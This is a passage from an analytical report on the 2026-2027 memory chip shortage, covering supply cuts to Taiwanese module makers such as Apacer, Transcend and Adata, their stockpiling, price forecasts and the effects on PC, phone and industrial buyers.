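Team Group's timing matches Chang's expectation of scarcity until mid-2027, and is just as hard to reconcile with a 70% cut for the full year. If deliveries improved in the second half, the first-half cut would have to be deeper than 70%, which is more than the October sources expected. But the shortage could also pass its peak because customers want less memory, in which case module makers might get no more chips than before.

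Team Group had also bought a building in New Taipei City that should raise its production capacity by about 50% from the second quarter of 2027. A company expecting to lose most of its DRAM supply that year would have little immediate use for more assembly lines. The purchase is only modest evidence against a 70% cut, however, because the building will last for many years and Team Group also makes flash products.

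| Who and when | Memory | Buyers affected | Period | Size of cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang, July | DRAM from major chip makers | Module makers | 2027 | About 70% |
| Gerry Chen, September | Supply from memory makers | Module makers | Probably into 2027 | Not specified |
| TrendForce, October | PC DRAM | PC makers and module makers | 2027 | Not specified ("may" shrink) |
| Industry sources, October | DRAM from leading makers | Not specified | Two to three quarters | 30–50% |
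| Team Group, November | Memory in general | Not specified | Peak from Q4 2026 to Q2 2027 | Not specified |

### Transcend's shortage and its DDR4 supply

In late 2025, Transcend had already told customers in a letter that it had received no new chip shipments since October and that its suppliers had sharply cut its fourth-quarter allocation, according to TweakTown. The suppliers were Samsung and SanDisk, an American maker of NAND flash. *Transcend warns memory supply tightness to last 3-5 months amid market turmoil* (Han and Strom) adds that the company's costs had risen by 50–100% in a single week. Transcend replied that the letter came from its sales team and was not its official position.

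Transcend's sales recovered quickly. Its revenue for April and May 2026 together exceeded its revenue for the whole first quarter, and its profit for the first nine months of the year was a record. The letter mainly concerned flash, and higher prices account for much of the recovery, so the episode does not prove that the missing chips arrived. But it shows why the notices of September 2026 are hard to interpret without a volume and a period, because a supplier can postpone deliveries for a quarter without cutting the full year's supply by nearly as large a proportion.

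In June 2026, Transcend said it had secured its DDR4 supply from Samsung through 2027, according to Han's *Transcend says Samsung DDR4 supply secured through 2027 as memory prices rise* (2026). This is the clearest evidence against a uniform 70% cut, because Samsung is one of the big three DRAM makers and Transcend is a fairly small module maker.

The arrangement could protect a large part of a module maker's business. If a company received 40% of its DRAM as DDR4 in 2026 and Samsung kept that volume unchanged, its total supply could not fall by more than 60%, even if it received no DDR5. But "secured" is vague, and Samsung may have promised a smaller volume than in 2026, or promised only to keep making the chips.

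The announcement also came seven weeks before Chang's warning, and in August Transcend said its suppliers had told it that supply could be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. The two statements are compatible if the August one mainly concerned DDR5 and flash. In June, Apacer described its relationship with Samsung as stable, and many of its industrial customers need DDR4, so Apacer may have similar protection for part of its supply.

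### Why record revenue is a poor guide to supply

Adata's net profit reached a record NT$12.61 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than seven times the figure of a year earlier, according to *威剛前3季賺贏過去25年！EPS衝101.47元 陳立白示警DRAM缺貨加劇* (吳, 2026). When prices have quadrupled, a company can sell slightly less memory and still report nearly four times the revenue, so the record profit doesn't necessarily mean that Adata was getting plenty of chips.

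Dividing the change in revenue by the change in price gives a rough estimate of the volume sold. The table uses TrendForce's contract prices for conventional DRAM, including its forecasts and estimates for 2026.

| Company and period | Change in revenue | Change in contract price | Implied change in volume sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apacer, Q4 2025, from previous quarter | Down 2.7% | Up 45–50% | Down 33–35% |
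| Apacer, Q1 2026, from previous quarter | Up 124% | Up 93–98% | Up 13–16% |
| Transcend, Q3 2026, from previous quarter | Down 14.6% | Up 13–18% | Down 24–28% |
| Adata, October 2026, from a year earlier | Up 282% | Up about 280–340% | Between down 13% and up 1% |

These estimates could be well off, because all three companies also sell flash and their selling prices do not follow contract prices exactly. Still, they show that revenue alone is a poor measure of volume. Han reported in *Adata revenue to dip slightly in 4Q26 as AI investment shifts overseas* (2026) that Adata's October revenue was its third-highest ever. By these estimates, the company may have sold no more by volume than a year earlier.

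Module makers can also sell much more or less than they receive. According to DIGITIMES, Apacer chose to sell cautiously in the fourth quarter of 2025, and its net profit rose by 90% while its revenue slipped. It could keep chips that arrived in one quarter and sell them at a higher price in the next, so its sales fell for a reason unrelated to chip makers' deliveries.

Profit is also a poor measure of how much DRAM module makers received. Chinese module makers reported enormous profits for the first nine months of 2026, in one case more than 300 times those of a year earlier. *China's memory module bellwethers post record profits as 3Q26 momentum fades* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes these profits to the sale of cheaply bought stock as contract prices surged. Several of the largest module makers earned much less in the third quarter than in the second, which suggests that this stock was running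 out but does not show that their suppliers had cut them off.

Transcend's third quarter is the most likely case of a real fall in supply. Revenue fell to NT$16.07 billion and net profit fell by 41.8%, according to 三立新聞網's *記憶體缺貨潮未解！「這大廠」前3季EPS賺62.7元創高 第四季供需成焦點*. Han (2026), in *Transcend Information’s 3Q26 profit falls 40%, 9M hits record*, links the decline to lower shipments and higher procurement costs. Transcend may have lacked chips, customers willing to pay, or both. In November its chairman expected memory prices to level off in the short term, DIGITIMES reported.

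Weak orders were part of the problem for other module makers. Adata expected lower revenue in the fourth quarter than in the third because customers were making year-end stock adjustments. Innodisk, a Taiwanese company that competes with Apacer for industrial customers, faced a double-digit fall in fourth-quarter revenue as industrial and Chinese customers changed their orders, according to 三立新聞網's *記憶體大廠Q3營收年增579.9% 目標價卻保守*. Expensive materials and inventory write-downs had already reduced its gross margin to 49.5% in the third quarter. Overpaying had become a real cost for Innodisk by the autumn, although Chang had considered it the lesser danger.

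### Apacer since July, and Chang's record as a forecaster

Chang does not appear to have publicly repeated, revised or withdrawn the 30% figure since July. The only newer article about Apacer that DIGITIMES had listed by late October reported that September revenue rose from both the previous month and a year earlier, helped by steady industrial demand. For the reasons above, that growth is weak evidence for or against the forecast.

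Chang's silence is also weak evidence. According to the headline of DIGITIMES's August article on 2027 allocations, buyers were keeping their purchases secret because they feared not getting enough. Apacer could have kept quiet for the same reason.

Chang's earlier predictions offer another way to judge the warning.

| Date | Forecast by Chang or Apacer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | The memory market would thrive in 2025 | Weak at first, then increasingly strong from the second quarter |
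| July 2024 | Price rises would ease in the second half of 2024 | Prices were falling by early 2025 |
| February 2025 | Prices would rise in the second quarter of 2025 | Contract prices for most DRAM products rose |
| March 2026 | No price reversal in 2026 | DRAM was still rising slightly in November, but NAND had fallen |
| July 2026 | DRAM up about 30% in the third quarter | Up 13–18% or about 40%, depending on the source |
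| July 2026 | NAND up more than 20% in the third quarter | Up less than 20%, by TrendForce's estimate |
| July 2026 | NAND scarce until mid-2027 | Doubtful since November |

Chang's record on the direction of prices is respectable. The July 2024 forecast is particularly useful because Chang expected a shortage to end, which a memory seller would not normally want customers to hear. Chang has also underestimated a boom. In March 2026, Apacer expected its average selling price to reach 2 to 2.5 times its earlier level, but by the second quarter, conventional DRAM contract prices were already about three times those of late 2025. None of these forecasts concerned the volume that chip makers would allocate, so they are only a loose test of the 30% figure.

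Estimates of how much DRAM prices rose in the third quarter differ. Eastmoney reported an increase of about 40%, a figure that TrendForce had taken from other reports. TrendForce's own estimate, published after the quarter had ended, was 13–18%, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Chang's forecast of 30% was too low if the 40% figure is right, and much too high if TrendForce's estimate is. In June, the investment bank Jefferies had forecast a larger increase than Chang, expecting memory prices to rise by 40–50% that quarter and another 30–40% in the next, according to DIGITIMES's *記憶體價格大漲延續至2027年 2028年才有望迎緩解契機* (2026).

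Industry revenue suggests that prices across the market rose by less than 40%. Counterpoint found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, according to DIGITIMES's *DRAM市場3Q26營收年增369% 三星市佔38%居冠* (2026). Applied to TrendForce's figure for the third quarter of 2025, this gives about $194 billion, or 25% more than in the second quarter of 2026. If prices had risen by 40%, the volume shipped would have fallen by about 10% in three months, which is unlikely when chip makers could sell nearly everything they made. A 30% price rise would imply that volume fell by 3–4%, while TrendForce's range implies that it grew by 6–11%. The calculation combines two firms' data and includes HBM, whose price rose more slowly, so it does not rule out a 30% rise for the chips that Apacer buys.

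Chang was right that DRAM prices would rise more slowly in the fourth quarter. TrendForce forecast an increase of 10–15% and relayed reports of about 20%, half the increase those reports gave for the third quarter.

The NAND forecast has held up less well. Chang expected flash to stay scarce until mid-2027, and this seemed right at first. In early August, DIGITIMES's industry sources expected buyers to have booked all available NAND capacity by the end of the month. By October, however, module makers were buying NAND wafers cautiously because prices had reached record highs that shops could not pass on. Chip makers were still limiting the supply of wafers, so module makers faced a shortage of both chips and willing buyers.

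NAND prices fell in November, and TrendForce expected further declines in 2027, even though capacity had looked fully booked in August. The same sources had described the big three's 2027 DRAM as sold out, and some of those bookings could fall through too.

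## How module makers are stockpiling, and which buyers go short

Module makers have prepared for smaller allocations by buying extra memory while they can still get it. Tom's Hardware reported that Apacer held NT$12.4 billion of inventory at the end of June 2026, up 48% from NT$8.38 billion three months earlier. Apacer was also arranging a five-year loan of up to NT$4 billion from a group of banks, partly to buy more chips whenever manufacturers had some to sell. This stock would protect Apacer if Chang is right about 2027, but a sharp fall in prices could wipe out more than one quarter's profit.

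### How much memory Apacer has

The 48% rise is in the value of Apacer's inventory, so the company may have had no more chips in June than in March. A company normally records inventory at what it paid, so the total rises as it replaces old chips with more expensive ones. If Apacer sold all its March stock and replaced it at prices 60% higher, in line with TrendForce's forecast for the quarter, it had about 8% fewer chips in June. If it kept all its March stock and added NT$4 billion of chips at the higher price, it had about 30% more.

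The true change probably lies between these figures, though both may be too high because Apacer had probably bought some of its March stock before the first-quarter price rise. The inventory also includes flash, whose price moved differently.

Either way, the stock is large. Goods sold in the first quarter cost Apacer roughly NT$3.6 billion, so NT$12.4 billion of stock would cover about ten months of sales at that rate, or six to seven months if each unit cost 60% more. If Apacer started 2027 with that much stock and then received chips at only 30% of the rate at which it sold them, it could keep sales steady for 9 to 15 months. It would run out of some products sooner, because it cannot fill DDR5 orders with spare DDR4 or flash.

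Apacer's inventory also helps explain why the company needs a loan despite record profits. Inventory grew by about NT$4 billion in the second quarter, more than the company's net profit of NT$2.7 billion. When chip prices are rising, a module maker has to spend much of its earnings replacing the chips it has just sold.

### What other module makers are doing

Adata can pay for far more stock from its own profits than Apacer can. It earned NT$10.77 billion in the second quarter, about four times as much as Apacer. DIGITIMES's *威剛2Q首度獲利突破百億元 記憶體買方2027恐無議價空間* (2026) attributes this profit partly to all-out purchasing and careful inventory management. Adata's profit for the first nine months of 2026, NT$33.65 billion according to 三立新聞網, was enough to buy Apacer's entire June stock more than two and a half times. Adata's chairman planned to work more closely with chip makers to secure supply for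 2027.

Team Group was also preparing for 2027. Han (2026) reported in *Adata, Team Group post record August revenue* that module makers were building inventory for that year. It is unclear how much Adata and Team Group have stockpiled, so it is hard to tell which is taking the bigger risk relative to its size.

Besides Apacer, at least one other smaller company borrowed. In July, the Taiwanese module maker 凌航 signed a three-year syndicated loan of NT$3.6 billion to stock up on memory for AI servers, cars, medical equipment and other uses, according to DIGITIMES's *凌航36億元聯貸案簽約 2H26重點布局伺服器RDIMM模組* (2026). It planned to concentrate on server RDIMMs, the product Chang expected to have the strongest pricing.

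### What Apacer could gain or lose

Buying early has probably paid off so far. TrendForce's third-quarter estimate and fourth-quarter forecast together imply a 24–36% rise in conventional DRAM contract prices since June. If Apacer had bought all NT$12.4 billion of its memory stock at June prices and its value rose at the same rate, the stock would have gained NT$3 billion to NT$4.4 billion by the end of the year. The flash in the stock probably gained less, since NAND prices fell in November.

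That gain happens only once. When Apacer sells the chips it bought at lower prices, it has to replace them at the new price, and its margin will shrink unless prices keep rising. Several large Chinese module makers seem to have reached this point in the third quarter.

A fall in prices would have the opposite effect. If NT$12.4 billion of stock lost 30% of its market value, the loss would be NT$3.7 billion, or about NT$3 billion after Taiwan's 20% corporate tax. Even the after-tax loss would be larger than Apacer's record quarterly profit.

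The loss in Apacer's accounts could be much smaller. Accounting rules require a write-down only when the company expects to sell inventory for less than it cost, after selling expenses. The NT$12.4 billion is essentially what Apacer paid, and chips bought before a price rise may be worth considerably more. The table shows the effect of a 30% price fall, ignoring selling expenses.

| Market value before the fall | Market value after the fall | Accounting loss |
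|---|---|---|
| NT$12.4 billion (same as cost) | NT$8.7 billion | NT$3.7 billion |
| NT$14.9 billion (20% above cost) | NT$10.4 billion | NT$2.0 billion |
| NT$17.7 billion (43% above cost) | NT$12.4 billion | None |

The chips Apacer buys last are therefore the riskiest. If fourth-quarter prices are 24–36% above June's, they would have to fall by 20–26% before memory bought at June prices was worth less than it cost, whereas any fall would cause a loss on memory bought in the fourth quarter. If Apacer spent the full NT$4 billion loan at fourth-quarter prices and they then fell by 30%, it would still owe NT$4 billion but its chips would be worth only NT$2.8 billion. Interest matters much less, at NT$120 million a year for an assumed rate of 3%.

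The price of one kind of memory can fall even during a general shortage. In July, DDR4 spot prices were steadying after an earlier wave of selling while DDR5 modules were reaching record prices, according to DIGITIMES's *DDR5模組現貨價格衝上新高 中系DRAM顆粒價差也拉近* (2026). The sell-off would have hurt anyone who had to sell DDR4 at the time more than a company that could wait.

### Whether the stockpile supports Chang's warning

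Apacer gains from scarcity because it raises the value of the company's stock. Each 1% increase in the value of what it held in June is worth about NT$124 million before tax. Apacer is too small to move world prices much, but its customers may take its warnings seriously, especially when Adata and Team Group give similar ones.

Borrowing to buy memory is better evidence that Apacer believes its own warning. A company that privately expected a glut would sell its inventory while prices were high, and would not want five years of debt to buy more. Chang's respectable record of predicting whether prices will rise or fall is another reason to take the warning seriously.

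Apacer's purchases are weak evidence for the 70% figure, because it would also have good reason to stock up if it expected a 30% cut or just higher prices. It built its June stock before Chang gave the figure, and at the start of June it still described its supply relationships as stable. 东方财富网 reported that other module makers shared Apacer's fear of having nothing to sell, but they rely on the same suppliers, so their purchases add only a little support.

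### How stockpiling can make a shortage worse

A company that builds up stock buys more memory than it uses, which leaves less for other buyers. Suppose again that module makers take 10 of every 100 units of conventional DRAM in 2026. If they all add three months of supply to their stock, they need another 2.5 units that year, which is more than the 1–2% shortfall TrendForce estimates for 2026.

PC makers and other companies are stocking up too. Realtek, a Taiwanese chip designer, increased its inventory from 107 to 136 days' worth in the third quarter because it was unsure of supply, according to *【瑞昱法說會 AI 摘要】2026/10/29* (吳, 2026), an AI-written summary of its investor call. Stocking up makes sense for each company, but together these purchases make memory harder to find, which gives everyone another reason to stock up.

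Stockpiling leaves module makers' customers with less memory in 2026 but more in 2027 than they would otherwise get. For example, if module makers receive 10 units in 2026 and sell only 8, they carry 2 into 2027. If Chang is right and they then receive only 3, they can still sell 5. Their supply would fall by 70%, but their sales would fall by 37.5%.

Stockpiling could also end the shortage suddenly if buyers with large stocks cut their orders, as Chinese cloud companies did with SSDs. Some contracts would slow this down. DIGITIMES's *南亞科DDR4私募大股東「底部支撐」 3Q26加劇緊缺推升合約價* (2026) reported that some of Nanya's large customers had offered to place orders they could not cancel or return in exchange for long-term supply. Customers left with too much DDR4 would have to keep it or try to resell it.

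### Small manufacturers and retail buyers

Companies with no supply agreement and little stock are in the weakest position. 金融界's *全球DRAM供应紧张，有中小企业5颗芯片也抢购，宇瞻科技贷款采购* (2026) reports that electronics makers have set up special teams to search eBay for memory and call hundreds of distributors, and that some small firms will buy as few as five chips. The article is an AI-written summary of outside information, so its details may be unreliable. It also says some firms are turning to second-hand and unofficial sellers, who may pass off old or refurbished chips as new, and that Apacer will use borrowed money to buy chips as soon as they appear on the market. If so, Apacer is competing with these firms for the same chips.

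Small PC builders and people upgrading their own computers mostly buy finished modules. DIGITIMES reported that in July the spot price of a 16-gigabyte consumer DDR5 module reached $190–200, and a 32-gigabyte module was approaching $500. These are trade prices, so shoppers would normally pay more.

A 16-gigabyte module needs eight 16-gigabit chips, which would have cost about $483 at the late-November spot price of $60.33 each, more than twice the July price of the finished module. Chip prices may have risen a lot in between, but the gap is large enough to suggest that sellers in July were using chips they had bought for less under contract. A module maker that loses its allocation may therefore be unable to replace it on the spot market without raising its prices far above those of its rivals.

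Retail buyers could also get less memory when module makers choose which customers to supply. In June, DIGITIMES reported that consumer demand was stagnant, while Apacer was targeting industrial customers, according to Han. In the earlier example, module makers sell 8 units in 2026 and 5 in 2027. If industrial customers take 3 units in both years, sales to everyone else fall from 5 units to 2, or by 60%.

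### PC and phone makers

Many customers are now buying less memory because of its price. World PC shipments fell more than 20% year on year in the third quarter of 2026 and are expected to fall 11.3% over the full year, according to IDC and Gartner figures cited by Realtek and reported by 吳. Realtek blamed expensive memory and processors. PC brands are also putting smaller SSDs in mainstream models to save money.

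Large brands can still do well in a shrinking market. *Acer's 3Q26 net income hits five-year high* (Lee, 2026) reports that Acer's third-quarter net income was 92.3% higher than a year earlier and that its profit margins improved. Acer may have raised prices or used parts it had bought earlier, so these results don't prove that it had all the memory it wanted. But a small PC builder that has to buy modules at the current price has fewer ways to protect its profit.

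Some PC makers or their suppliers also could not get enough memory. Chicony Power, which makes power supplies, had a weaker third quarter because notebook demand slowed and its customers faced severe memory shortages, according to *Chicony Power profit hit by notebooks in Q3 2026* (Tu, 2026). A manufacturer that cannot get memory has no use for a computer's other parts, so the shortage also hurts companies that don't buy memory.

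The evidence on phones is less precise. TrendForce's forecast that shipments will fall again in 2027 implies that they also fell in 2026. In October, Largan, a Taiwanese camera lens maker, reported that its phone customers had cut their production plans (黃, 2026, *大立光法說》Q3 EPS達39.62元 林恩平曝「1好1壞」*). Its third-quarter revenue was 11.5% lower than a year earlier. Memory may not be the main reason, because Largan also said the busiest period for new phone models had passed. But TrendForce separately found that memory costs were holding back phone production.

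Evertiq reported that phone makers were still buying a minimum amount of flash storage to stay on good terms with suppliers. A customer that stops buying may struggle to get an allocation later. Module makers are in a similar position, so they have reason to keep accepting chips even when their own customers are ordering less.

### Industrial customers

Industrial customers can usually afford higher memory prices because memory is a small part of what their products cost. Suppose a $10,000 machine and a $600 laptop each contain $50 of memory. If the price of memory quadruples, both cost another $150 to make, which is 1.5% of the machine's price but 25% of the laptop's. Stopping production of the machine, or redesigning and retesting it for another type of memory, could easily cost more than $150 a unit.

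Suppliers' results suggest that these customers are paying. 英柏得, a Taiwanese company that mainly makes industrial flash storage, had a gross margin of 58.5% in the first nine months of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *工業AI儲存浪潮點火 英柏得搭上記憶體漲價、AI設備需求* (2026). *GoldKey Technology posts record 3Q26 profit as industrial share rises* (Han, 2026) reported a similar pattern at GoldKey, which is probably the English name of 凌航. Cheap inventory may account for part of both companies' profits. Industrial customers also refuse some prices, as Innodisk's falling orders in the fourth quarter show.

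For buyers that depend on DDR4, the greater danger is that nobody will have enough to sell them. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 reported in 2025 that Winbond's president, Chen Pei-ming, had said DDR4 lacks the error correction it would need on manufacturing processes finer than 12 nanometres. Chen concluded that once the big three move their lines to newer processes, they cannot go back to making DDR4, which leaves Winbond and Nanya as the main suppliers. Winbond profits from that view, and Samsung can still make DDR4 on any older lines it keeps, as its supply arrangement with Transcend suggests.

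But alternative suppliers are running out of unreserved DRAM. Winbond has sold all its DRAM for 2027, and cloud companies and four of Nanya's shareholders had reserved capacity at Nanya by June 2026. A small equipment maker willing to pay four times the old price for DDR4 may still have to stop production because larger customers have already booked the chips.
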